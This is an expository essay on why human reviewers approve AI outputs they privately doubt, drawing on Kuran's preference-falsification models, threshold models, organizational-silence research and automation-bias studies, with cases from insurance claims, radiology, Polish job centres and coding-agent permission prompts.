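# Why human reviewers may endorse AI outputs they privately doubt

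## What a reviewer's approval is meant to show

In human review of AI outputs, a person must approve, change or reject what an AI system produces before the output takes effect, or before a developer uses it to train the system further. The reviewer may be an insurer's doctor, a radiologist or a programmer. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three older fields. In aviation the human in the loop prevented unintended harm, in autonomous weapons a person authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning people's responses became training data. A reviewer today may serve all three purposes with one click.

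Reviewers sometimes approve outputs they doubt. They also approve wrong outputs they never doubted, and an observer can't tell the two cases apart.

### Three settings

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that an algorithm at the insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the test did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The algorithm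 was far simpler than a modern AI system, but the review step is similar in that a person signs off on the software's output.

Medical scans are a second setting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that searches a head scan for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the image and decides what to do, and a senior radiologist may audit the decision later. Such tools are already used at scale, as in the German breast-screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. Its software labelled some scans as confidently normal and some as confidently suspicious, and gave no prediction for the rest.

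The third and newest setting is manual approval of a coding agent, an AI program that carries out a programming task in many steps and runs commands on the user's computer. The agent stops before a command and asks for permission. The user therefore both wants the job finished and is responsible for stopping it. Mitchell and colleagues' paper centres on this double role.

### What the signature should prove

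In each setting, someone relies on the approval without having seen the review: a policyholder, a patient, or a company whose files the agent can delete. They take it to mean that a competent person looked at this particular output, had the power to stop it, and would have done so if it had seemed wrong.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn that expectation into four conditions. The reviewer needs causal power, meaning that some action open to them really changes the outcome. They need epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. They need self-control, meaning that they are free to choose the right action and attentive enough to carry it out. And they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent the harm. An approval is good evidence about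 an output only when all four conditions hold, and the approval itself doesn't show whether they do.

Regulators use a similar test. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, requires that a person have real influence over a decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its example, a hiring manager sees candidates sorted into red, amber and green, studies the greens, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one. Such a test is hard to apply from outside. Green (2021) found in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policies consistently condemn rubber-stamping but give no standard for recognising it.

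### Private judgement, recorded verdict and override rate

A review produces a private judgement and a recorded verdict. The private judgement is what the reviewer believes about the output, whether or not they share it. The recorded verdict is the approval, change or rejection that they enter and others can see. Part of the trouble is that an organisation keeps only the recorded verdict.

Polish job centres show how much a reviewer's recorded approval can differ from their private opinion. From 2014, a computer system scored unemployed people on 24 questions and sorted them into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. (The government later decided to scrap it, as AlgorithmWatch reported in *Poland*.) Counsellors could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found staff who were critical of the algorithm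 but reluctant to override it, and who worked around it without openly correcting it, so their recorded decisions alone would have made them look satisfied with it.

An override is a recorded verdict that departs from the AI's output, and the override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs reviewed. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording shared work between people and AI agents, lets a reviewer approve, reject, edit, abstain or escalate. It also separates edits that keep the AI's decision from edits that replace it. A claims reviewer who rewrites the explanation but keeps the coverage decision has overridden part of the output, but not the part the claimant cares about most. Two offices may therefore have the same override rate even if one mostly changes decisions and the other mostly rewrites explanations.

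The override rate can also miss human influence. In Poland, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed 0.58% of the computed profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Counsellors also decided how to enter people's answers. The form had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to work, so they picked a substitute such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". These choices went into the score but did not count as overrides.

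### Four explanations

There are several possible explanations when a reviewer approves an output that was wrong or that they doubted. The reviewer may have believed the output was wrong but approved it anyway because objecting seemed likely to hurt them or achieve nothing. Social scientists have studied such behaviour as preference falsification and organizational silence. Or the reviewer may never have doubted the output because they accepted the AI's answer instead of checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. The reviewer may also have had a doubt but reasonably deferred, because they had good grounds for thinking the AI was more likely to be right. Finally, the review may have had no effect on the decision. The organisation needed a signature, perhaps to satisfy a legal duty or to settle who takes the blame, and would have gone ahead with the output whatever the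 reviewer entered.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, even in a single afternoon. They are still worth distinguishing, and a hypothetical example shows how hard that is.

### One log, five histories

In one day, a reviewer in a benefits office receives 200 AI-drafted decisions to grant or refuse claims. The reviewer approves 198 and overrides 2, an approval rate of 99%. The office manager sees only these figures. If both overrides were correct, the reviewer's day could still have gone in at least five different ways that would have produced these figures.

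The AI may be nearly faultless. It made two mistakes and the reviewer caught both.

Or the AI made 20 mistakes and the reviewer noticed every one, but each override needs a written justification that goes to a supervisor who dislikes overrides. The reviewer objected to the two worst mistakes and let the other 18 through, keeping those doubts hidden.

On another version of the day the AI again made 20 mistakes, and the reviewer, skimming, noticed two. The other 18 looked fine.

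In the example of reasonable deference, the AI made five mistakes, and the reviewer doubted 20 drafts, including the five wrong ones. In two cases a document in the file settled the matter, and the reviewer overrode the AI. For the other 18, the reviewer had only a hunch, and knew from past appeals that the AI is right five times in six when it conflicts with a hunch of this sort. Of those 18 drafts, 15 were right and three were wrong, so approving them all let three errors through. Overriding them all would have corrected the three errors but reversed 15 correct decisions.

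In the last version, the letters go out overnight from the AI's drafts, and overrides go to a folder that nobody opens. The AI makes 20 mistakes and the reviewer notices them all, but after entering two overrides, the reviewer remembers that nobody opens the folder and approves the rest. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this override a "pseudo-option".

| What lay behind the log | Wrong drafts | Drafts the reviewer doubted | Overrides recorded | Wrong decisions that took effect |
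|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly faultless AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Doubt hidden | 20 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Doubt never formed | 20 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Deferring reasonable | 5 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| No power to change anything | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The manager can see only the overrides column, which is the same in every row. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is strong or because the review is ceremonial, and they warn against confusing the two. The table suggests that "ceremonial" is too broad a word, since it covers reviewers in very different positions.

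If the office had a sample of drafts rechecked independently and estimated that 20 of the 200 were wrong, it could conclude that at least 18 errors had got past the reviewer, because two overrides can correct at most two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate in this way. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That claim is too strong for a short run of cases. If the machine errs independently once in a thousand outputs, about 82% of days with 200 outputs contain no errors, and a careful reviewer would rightly approve everything on those days. The error rate also can't distinguish the second row of the table from the third, because those rows differ only in what the reviewer doubted, which an ordinary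 log doesn't record.

Coding agents supply a real case of the same ambiguity. Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent put to them, so they were hardly people who agree to everything. Anthropic took the 97% as a sign of reflexive clicking, while granting that most of the commands were probably safe. The percentage fits either reading. To learn more, the company had to plant an error: it swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. This is strong evidence that approval was a poor filter in that study. It leaves open why the other 910 said yes. Some presumably never read the command. Others may have read it, had a doubt and clicked anyway, since they were working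 in a test environment and not on their own projects. (Anthropic published the result while making an automated check the default in place of these requests, so it had an interest in the comparison.)

A high override rate would not prove good oversight either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against equating the two and recommends reading the rate alongside case reviews. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes override frequency among the indicators in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). But the checklist treats a system that needs frequent intervention as badly designed and unfit for use until someone fixes it.

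### Why the cause matters

A manager who wants fewer wrong letters to go out has to know which row of the table describes the office. If reviewers are hiding doubts, training them to spot errors won't help, because they already spot them. The remedy is to make objecting easier and safer, for instance by dropping the written justification or keeping the supervisor out of it. That won't help reviewers who noticed no error, who need more time, fewer cases, or a procedure that requires them to reach their own view before they see the machine's.

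Where deference is reasonable, requiring reviewers to override the AI more often does harm. A target of 20 overrides a day would push the reviewer in the example into spoiling 15 sound decisions to repair 3. It would be better to improve the AI, or to give the reviewer information the AI lacks, so that a doubt becomes worth acting on. This case is also hard to judge by the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer has the power to intervene, is attentive and means well, but whether they have enough knowledge depends on whether one compares them with a layperson or with the AI.

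If a reviewer's override doesn't affect the outcome, neither courage nor attention will help, and the organisation has to make the override count or abolish the step. Leaving the step unchanged creates another problem. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. If the AI really is nearly faultless, the review doesn't need fixing, though the office might reasonably ask whether checking 200 cases a day is the best use of the reviewer's time.

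## The view that reviewers hide their doubts

People who explain rubber-stamping by concealment think many real approvals are like the 18 in the benefits office where reviewers hid a doubt. In their view, the reviewers saw the error, but recording an objection would have caused them more trouble than they were willing to accept.

Two bodies of research, both older than modern AI, support this explanation. Economists have studied people who publicly back what they privately dislike, and management researchers have studied employees who know of a problem but don't tell their superiors. Neither body of research was about software, so it is unclear whether the findings apply to someone approving an AI's output.

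### What approving pays and what it costs

Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, modelled votes that everyone can see. Each voter has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot. They also face social pressure and get some satisfaction from being honest, which Kuran calls integrity. They misstate their preference when they gain more from doing so than they lose. A policy that few people favour privately can therefore win strong public support.

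Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models the trade-off with simple mathematics. A person's payoff from taking a public position has two parts. The reputational part grows with the number of people who publicly take the same position, because members of a camp give one another company, support and a sense of importance. The integrity part shrinks as what the person says moves further from what they think.

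The same trade-off can be written for a reviewer. Let *d* stand for how strongly the reviewer privately favours rejecting an output, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let *s* stand for the share of colleagues whom the reviewer expects to object. The reviewer approves when

*f*(1 − *s*) + *N*(1 − *d*) > *F*(*s*) + *N*(*d*)

Here *f* is the reputational reward for approving, which rises as more colleagues approve, and *F* is the reward for objecting, which rises as more of them object. *N* is the satisfaction of having been honest. Moving the terms around gives

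*f*(1 − *s*) − *F*(*s*) > *N*(*d*) − *N*(1 − *d*)

The left side is what approving adds to the reviewer's standing. The right side is what approving costs a doubter in self-respect.

As an invented example, suppose that *f*(1 − *s*) = 1 + 4(1 − *s*), *F*(*s*) = 1 + 4*s*, and *N*(*x*) = 3*x*. The reviewer then approves whenever 8*s* + 6*d* is less than 7. A reviewer with strong doubts (*d* = 0.9) approves if they expect fewer than 20% of colleagues to object. Even a reviewer who is completely against the output (*d* = 1) approves if they expect fewer than 12.5% to object. So if everyone in the office expects no objections, there won't be any, even if every reviewer wants the output rejected. Kuran describes a similar case in which the government has unanimous public support even though a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as anyone can.

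If people cared only about reputation, they would all switch sides at the same moment. In the model they also care about integrity, so those who feel most strongly speak first and hold out longest against the pressure. The overrides that reach the log should therefore come from the strongest doubts, and mild but correct doubts are the most likely to go unrecorded. This fits the benefits reviewer who objected only to the two worst mistakes.

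Kuran's 1989 model assumes that people ignore the effect of their choice on the outcome, because one citizen has almost no influence on who governs. In AI review, however, a reviewer who rejects a refusal letter may well stop it. The side of the inequality for objecting therefore needs another term, the value the reviewer places on getting the case right multiplied by the chance that an objection changes the decision. If the value is 20 and the chance is one in ten, the term adds 2. The reviewer then approves only when 8*s* + 6*d* is less than 5, so someone with *d* = 0.9 objects even if nobody else does. If the chance falls to one in a hundred, the term adds only 0.2, and the same reviewer, expecting no support, approves again.

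Concealment is thus harder to explain in a reviewer with real power than in a citizen under a dictatorship. Either the penalty for objecting must be large compared with what the reviewer cares about, or the reviewer must think that objecting won't change anything. Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, does give people a stake in the outcome, which he calls "intrinsic utility". But Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, thought the book neglected the wish to influence decisions, which is strongest in small groups, where a single vote may decide the outcome.

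Rasmusen also asked why other people should care about someone's stated preference. *Acceptable Discourse*, a later economic model, answers that opinions are evidence of a person's values, which others reward or punish. Similarly, a supervisor may take a reviewer's override of one draft as a sign that the reviewer is slow or dislikes the new system.

### Ten reviewers and one missing objector

The reward for objecting depends on how many others object, so each reviewer has what Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls a threshold, the number of other people who must act before a given person does. At that number, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person.

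Suppose ten reviewers use the same faulty AI tool and can see how many colleagues have objected to it. Each reviewer has a threshold, which is the number of objections they need to see before they object too. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one reviewer at each. The reviewer with threshold 0 objects first, which prompts the reviewer with threshold 1 to object. Their two objections prompt the reviewer with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have objected.

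If the reviewer who needed one objection instead needs two, perhaps because their doubt is slightly weaker or their supervisor slightly stricter, only the reviewer with threshold 0 objects. Everyone else is waiting for at least two objections. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of objectors drops from ten to one. A manager would probably conclude that the first office distrusts the tool and that the second is satisfied with it, apart from one difficult colleague.

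Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 potential rioters with thresholds from 0 to 99, and he changed one threshold in the same way. His conclusion that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes" applies directly to override rates.

The example depends on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people make occasional mistakes, acting a little too early or too late. In groups of 100 or more, most of the fragility disappeared because somebody eventually acted by chance and filled the gap. In groups of ten, it largely remained. The standard error, which they used to measure how unpredictable the result was, was 21 percentage points in these small groups after 100 rounds, compared with 27 when nobody made mistakes. A large claims department might therefore overcome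 the absence of one objector, but in a small team of specialists that absence could still keep others from objecting.

Reviewers also have to know about one another's objections, and in many offices they don't. If each of the ten sees only their own queue, the reviewer with threshold 0 objects and the other nine see nothing, so even the first office produces a single objector. In Kuran's model, people respond to the share of opposition they *expect*, and people who see only approvals will expect little. Each doubter may then take the others' approvals as sincere. Social scientists call this a collective illusion, in which most members of a group go along with something they reject because they wrongly believe that most of the others accept it.

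Kuran set out to explain why a collective illusion can end suddenly. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Most politically important Iranians had rushed to join the Shah's new party a few years earlier, and many of them resented having to. Kuran argues that nobody could see how weak the regime was because its opponents had hidden their views from one another as well as from the police.

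He traces the collapse largely to a loosening of repression. In his model, a change in rewards and punishments can both prepare and start a revolution, while growing discontent alone can only prepare one. If reviewers behave this way, an AI tool could get steadily worse without the override rate rising, and the rate could then jump when a new supervisor arrives. A long, stable record of approvals would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers are content.

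The sudden change also makes evidence about people's earlier views less reliable. Kuran points out in the 1995 book that a revolution gives people who had been content a reason to claim they always opposed the old regime. After an AI system fails publicly, reviewers have a similar reason to say they never trusted it. Some will be telling the truth, but an investigator who only starts asking then will have trouble identifying them.

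Reviewers may also follow one another without hiding anything. Rasmusen objected that the 1995 book doesn't work this possibility fully into its theory. People sometimes conform because they trust others' judgement more than their own, as when a group at a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. A reviewer who sees nine colleagues approve similar outputs may reasonably conclude that the outputs are fine. An office of such reviewers could show the same all-or-nothing pattern as one where reviewers hide their doubts out of fear. The two offices would differ in reviewers' private answers, because a reviewer convinced by colleagues has no doubt left to hide. Experiments that compare public with private answers rely on this difference.

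### When the reasons are false too

Review forms often ask for a reason as well as a verdict. A reviewer who approves a refusal they think is wrong may have to write that the medical evidence doesn't support the claim. In the 1995 book, Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, which means misrepresenting what one knows under social pressure, usually to make a feigned preference believable. For example, someone who pretends to favour a policy has to argue for it and keep quiet about the arguments against it.

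A reviewer who gives a false reason for approving an AI's refusal misleads appeals officers in a way that only clicking "approve" would not. In the file, the AI and a trained person seem to have reached the same conclusion for a stated reason, when only the AI reached it. An officer who reads this has grounds to trust the refusal more than if no one had reviewed it.

Kuran argues that over time such statements change what people really believe. Nobody can think through every question alone, so people take most of their views from what others say. If those who know the objections to a practice never feel safe voicing them, newcomers don't hear the objections and come to support the practice sincerely.

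Suppose the experienced reviewers in an office know that their AI tool miscounts irregular earnings, but they approve its drafts anyway and write the expected reasons. Four years later most of them have left, and their replacements, who learned the job from those files, approve drafts with the same error without any doubt. An anonymous survey would have found widespread private disagreement in the first year but almost none in the fifth. A researcher who surveyed the office in the fifth year could fairly report that doubts don't form there, even though the approvals began with reviewers concealing their doubts.

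This part of the theory is the hardest to apply to reviewers. Kuran's main cases are communism in Eastern Europe, caste in India and affirmative action in the United States, where beliefs had decades or longer to change. Among reviewers, staff turnover would have to produce the same change in a few years. Kuran also expects private knowledge to last longer where people learn from their own experience, or where a few dissenters keep talking. Reviewers handle the outputs every day, which should protect their private knowledge to some extent. But reading a thousand letters helps little if they never learn which ones an appeal overturned.

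### How an organisation comes to be silent

People in Kuran's models take their cue from a crowd, but in a workplace the cue often comes from managers. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 paper on organizational silence, Morrison and Milliken trace how managers pass this cue to staff.

The process begins with managers' fear of bad news. Most people find criticism threatening, and managers find it especially threatening when it comes from subordinates. They also tend to consider criticism from subordinates less accurate. Many managers hold unstated beliefs that employees are selfish and avoid effort, that senior management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

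A manager with these fears and beliefs has little reason to set up ways for staff to raise criticism. Decisions move to the top, staff surveys are rare, and the manager mostly consults people who are likely to agree. Someone who brings bad news anyway may meet annoyance or hostility.

Employees make sense of all this together, often from second-hand stories, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless. The belief can be exaggerated. If someone dissents and then misses an expected promotion, colleagues may blame the dissent, even if it wasn't the reason. Management takes the silence for consensus. Employees who feel shut out become less committed, and so begin to resemble the selfish employees management had imagined.

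Morrison and Milliken write that when employees criticise a planned change, managers may assume that the employees feel personally threatened or don't understand the change. A reviewer who often overrides a new AI tool invites both suspicions, because the tool might one day replace the reviewer and few reviewers know how it works. A manager who has promised savings from the tool has a further motive to believe these suspicions.

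Other parts of Morrison and Milliken's account fit less well. They expect shared beliefs to form most readily among people who talk often and depend on one another's work. Reviewers who each clear a separate queue, perhaps from home, have fewer chances to compare experiences. They may still be afraid to object, but each would have to learn that fear separately.

Morrison and Milliken present the model as a theory, and the evidence covers its individual steps more than the whole sequence. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. NYU Stern, where both of them teach, later summarised a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. People who felt they had little power withheld more, but the effect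 was much weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input. The official reason for having a person review AI output is to give them power over it. These findings suggest that a reviewer who formally has that power but doesn't feel it would tend to keep quiet.

### Forty interviews

The best-known figure on silence at work comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003). The researchers interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. The employees worked in consulting, financial services, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their current jobs for an average of four years. In interviews of 25 to 45 minutes, the researchers asked them whether they felt comfortable raising problems with superiors, what they had kept back, and why. They then sorted the answers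 into categories.

Thirty-four of the 40 (85%) recalled at least one time when they didn't feel able to tell their bosses about a problem that mattered to them. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, 23% said they were not comfortable at all, and the rest could speak only to some people or about some issues. People most often withheld concerns about a colleague's or boss's competence (37.5%), followed by concerns about how the organisation worked (35%).

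Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. These 26 said nothing to management even though they knew that others agreed with them, so they at least were not under a collective illusion.

The 85% is the share of employees who had kept quiet about a concern at least once, so it includes someone who speaks up 99 times and stays silent once. It isn't the share of concerns that employees suppress. The sample was small, young and made up of volunteers who knew the study was about when people speak up at work, and they described past events from memory. Milliken and colleagues suspected that any wish to look good would have led people to under-report silence, since MBA students like to think of themselves as able to speak up. The study shows that withholding concerns is an ordinary experience among such employees,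 but it can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer withholds a doubt about an output.

Most of those who could speak about only some issues said that they could raise problems with specific tasks or projects, but not with the organisation more generally. This may matter more for AI review than the headline figure, because an override is an objection to a specific task. If reviewers are like these employees, many will correct a single wrong draft without much worry, but keep quiet about any broader doubt that the tool is fit for the job. The staff in the Polish job centres who disliked the algorithm had this broader kind of doubt, though they were also reluctant to override single results.

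### Fear, resignation and loyalty

People keep quiet for different reasons. In the 2003 interviews many gave more than one, so the percentages overlap.

Fear was the most common motive, and more people feared social consequences than retaliation. Thirty per cent worried about getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% about damaging a relationship, while 22.5% mentioned retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues explain why a label can be so damaging: coworkers stop trusting the person and then stop cooperating, so the person can no longer do the job well. An employer could therefore keep a promise never to punish an override without removing the fear, because a reviewer may be thinking about the colleagues who have to rework every rejected case.

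A quarter of the participants described resignation, asking "why bother" or expecting that nothing would change. A resigned reviewer isn't afraid of anyone. In the inequality, this person's reputational reward for approving may be close to zero, but the chance that objecting makes a difference is also close to zero, so even the small effort of objecting is enough to favor approval. An example is the reviewer in the benefits office who remembers that nobody opens the override folder. Morrison and Milliken count such a person as silent, since their definition covers futility as well as danger. Kuran's term, preference falsification, fits badly because it describes a response to social pressure, and there may be none here.

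A fifth wanted to protect someone else. One woman in financial services liked her boss and didn't want to go over his head: "He'll feel like I am snitching on him." There are usually people behind software too, and an override may expose the colleague who set up the tool or a friend who passed the same case at an earlier stage. Hiding a doubt to protect them isn't preference falsification either, if the reviewer acts out of kindness and not under pressure. Kuran makes a similar exception for someone who keeps bad medical news from a dying patient.

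These motives look the same in an override log, but they call for different changes. Anonymity would help a frightened reviewer but not a resigned one, who needs to see an objection change something. A loyal reviewer might report errors freely if the reports didn't point to a particular person.

### Signing compared with keeping quiet

Most of the workplace research concerns people who said nothing. A reviewer who hides a doubt usually can't stay silent, because they have to enter a verdict unless the system lets them abstain or pass the case on. In his 1995 book, Kuran distinguishes self-censorship, which is only withholding one's view, from preference falsification, which requires a performance. Approving an output that one thinks is wrong is a brief performance. It also has consequences that silence in a meeting may not have, because the approval sends the letter.

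The difference weakens the case for concealment in one way. If people find it hard to misrepresent their views, giving an outright false approval should be harder than saying nothing. Some of the 34 employees who had kept quiet might have refused to sign a statement that all was well. The 2003 study therefore doesn't measure how many reviewers would approve something they disbelieve, and the figure could be well below 85%.

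The form of the approval also makes falsification easy, because clicking "approve" may not feel like asserting anything. A reviewer can tell themselves that it means "I have no proof that this is wrong" or "this follows the procedure", and so avoid the discomfort on which Kuran's integrity term depends. Requiring the reviewer to write "I have read this and believe it is correct" would probably increase that discomfort, but it is hard to say in advance whether it would produce more objections or only more false statements.

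People can also go from keeping quiet to pretending to agree. One man in information systems told Milliken and colleagues that he had raised a concern about some policies and was told to shut up. He said he had become a "yes man" because he couldn't risk losing his job.

Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, explains that someone who joins a riot shows only that they would rather riot than not. They may not want a new government, and may simply think it dangerous to stay out of the riot. Likewise, a reviewer who approves an output shows only that they preferred approving it to the alternatives, given the consequences of each, and may not have thought the output was right.

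### A reviewer alone at a screen

The theory seems to apply only when reviewers have an audience, and many don't. A person working from home may approve the 140th draft of the day with nobody watching. Kuran treats private voting booths as free of preference falsification, because nobody there can reward or punish the voter. If reviewing alone is like voting in private, a reviewer with doubts should act with integrity and object. When they don't, there must be another explanation, such as tiredness or simple trust in the AI.

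But a reviewer's verdict is less private than a secret ballot, because the system usually stores it with a name and a time. A supervisor can look it up later or see it reflected in a monthly chart of override rates. To feel pressure, the reviewer only has to expect that somebody may look later and think less of them. That expectation can be wrong, since Kuran allows for pressures that people partly imagine. Logs may also make objections more conspicuous than approvals, because an override requires a comment or sends an alert, while an approval only adds one to a total.

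This reply works only where the audience cares about agreement. Suppose the manager looks only at the number of cases completed, and an override takes five minutes while an approval takes ten seconds. A reviewer who approves a doubtful draft to meet the target is responding to a shortage of time, and might openly tell the manager that they thought the draft was wrong. More time would solve this problem, but it would do little for a reviewer who has time to spare and fears the monthly chart.

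A secret ballot would let reviewers express doubts without being identified, but organisations have a reason not to offer one. The New Republic's review of the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* called secret ballots a mixed blessing because exposing judgements to public scrutiny is sometimes valuable. With AI outputs, the organisation often wants a named person who can explain the decision afterwards. Naming reviewers makes them accountable to patients or claimants, but it also makes them visible to managers who would prefer fewer overrides.

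Whether the pressure comes from the manager or from colleagues also matters. Kuran's model produces sudden cascades only because the reward for agreeing grows with the number of people who agree. If a manager dislikes every override equally, each reviewer faces a fixed penalty, and learning that others have objected does not change the reviewer's decision. If the manager instead looks for reviewers who stand out from the average, the number of other objectors does matter, because a 10% override rate is conspicuous where the norm is 1% but ordinary where it is 12%. Showing reviewers one another's override counts could then set off a wave of objections, but it should have little effect under a fixed penalty.

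## The view that the doubt never forms

Psychologists who study people working with machines have long had a simpler explanation for bad approvals than hidden doubt, which is that the reviewer looks at the output, sees nothing wrong and approves it in good faith. The benefits reviewer who skimmed 200 drafts and noticed two of the 20 errors did this. The person at home approving the 140th draft of the day may be doing it too, and social pressure is a poor explanation for that case.

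One argument for this view is that a reviewer who conceals a doubt has to find the error and then decide to keep quiet about it, while a reviewer who makes an honest mistake only has to miss the error. Errors in fluent letters, medical images and long command logs are easy to miss. People have also adopted a machine's errors in experiments where they had no supervisor to please and earned money for being right. In one of these experiments, people who could ask the machine were wrong far more often than people who couldn't, but were far more confident in their answers.

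### Missing an error and following one

The idea comes from aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated aids in the 1990s and described automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. Complacency, a related term, is the tendency to scrutinise a machine less as one comes to trust it. In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both tendencies by where people direct their attention.

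These researchers distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. In an error of omission, the machine fails to flag a problem, and the person who relies on it misses the problem too. For example, screening software labels a scan as normal, and the radiologist glances at it and overlooks a tumour. In an error of commission, the machine recommends something wrong, and the person does it despite evidence to the contrary. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases and gave patients unnecessary drugs in a tenth of them.

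A reviewer who approves a flawed draft is more likely to be sincere if the error is an omission than if the draft contradicts something on the screen. Suppose a drafted refusal ignores a medical certificate on page 40 of the claimant's file. A reviewer who reads only the draft finds nothing wrong with it and so never doubts it. If instead the draft states an income that differs from the one on a payslip displayed beside it, a reviewer who approves the draft may have overlooked the payslip, or may have seen it and approved the draft anyway.

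### What the reviewer looks at

Reviewers have limited attention, and AI systems give them more to look at. Coding agents are an extreme case. Mitchell and colleagues list the reasoning, plans, tool choices and messages a user would have to follow, and note that agents produce this material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. They describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention.

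Even a little extra material can draw attention away from the thing under review. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people judging an AI's advice on shift plans. When the screen also showed explanations, people looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. The researchers concluded that reading the explanation had replaced independent checking. But people did not accept significantly more of the advice, so the study does not clearly show that the explanations changed their decisions.

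People who do check tend to agree with the AI less. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with the AI's advice in 50% of the trials where they said they had used the evidence, and in 64% of the trials where they had not. But the participants chose when to look, and someone who already has a doubt has more reason to open the evidence, so the difference does not prove that looking produces doubt.

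The AI's answer can also change what a person looks for. A radiologist who opens a head scan without help asks what is wrong with the patient. If software has already highlighted a region as a possible bleed, it is easier to ask whether that region is a bleed. The radiologist can answer that question carefully and correctly and still miss a fracture elsewhere. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer anchoring, and it often occurs with confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes.

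In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study of hiring, participants who screened résumés without AI advice chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. Those who received biased recommendations made much the same choices as the AI, whichever group it favoured and however strong the bias. If most participants had started with firm preferences, they would presumably have resisted the advice when it favoured one group or the other. The result is consistent with participants having no settled view until they saw the AI's recommendation.

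AI advice doesn't always make people think less. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 158 respondents wrote comments on how an AI had affected their decisions, and seven said it had made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Seven is a small share, but the researchers collected free comments and did not ask everyone about this effect.

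### Reasons that take the place of checking

A reviewer who finds an AI system's fluent explanation sensible may feel that the checking is done, even though an explanation ought to make the output easier to check than a verdict alone, since the reviewer can look for flaws in the reasons. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers similarly assumed that code was correct because it had passed its automated tests.

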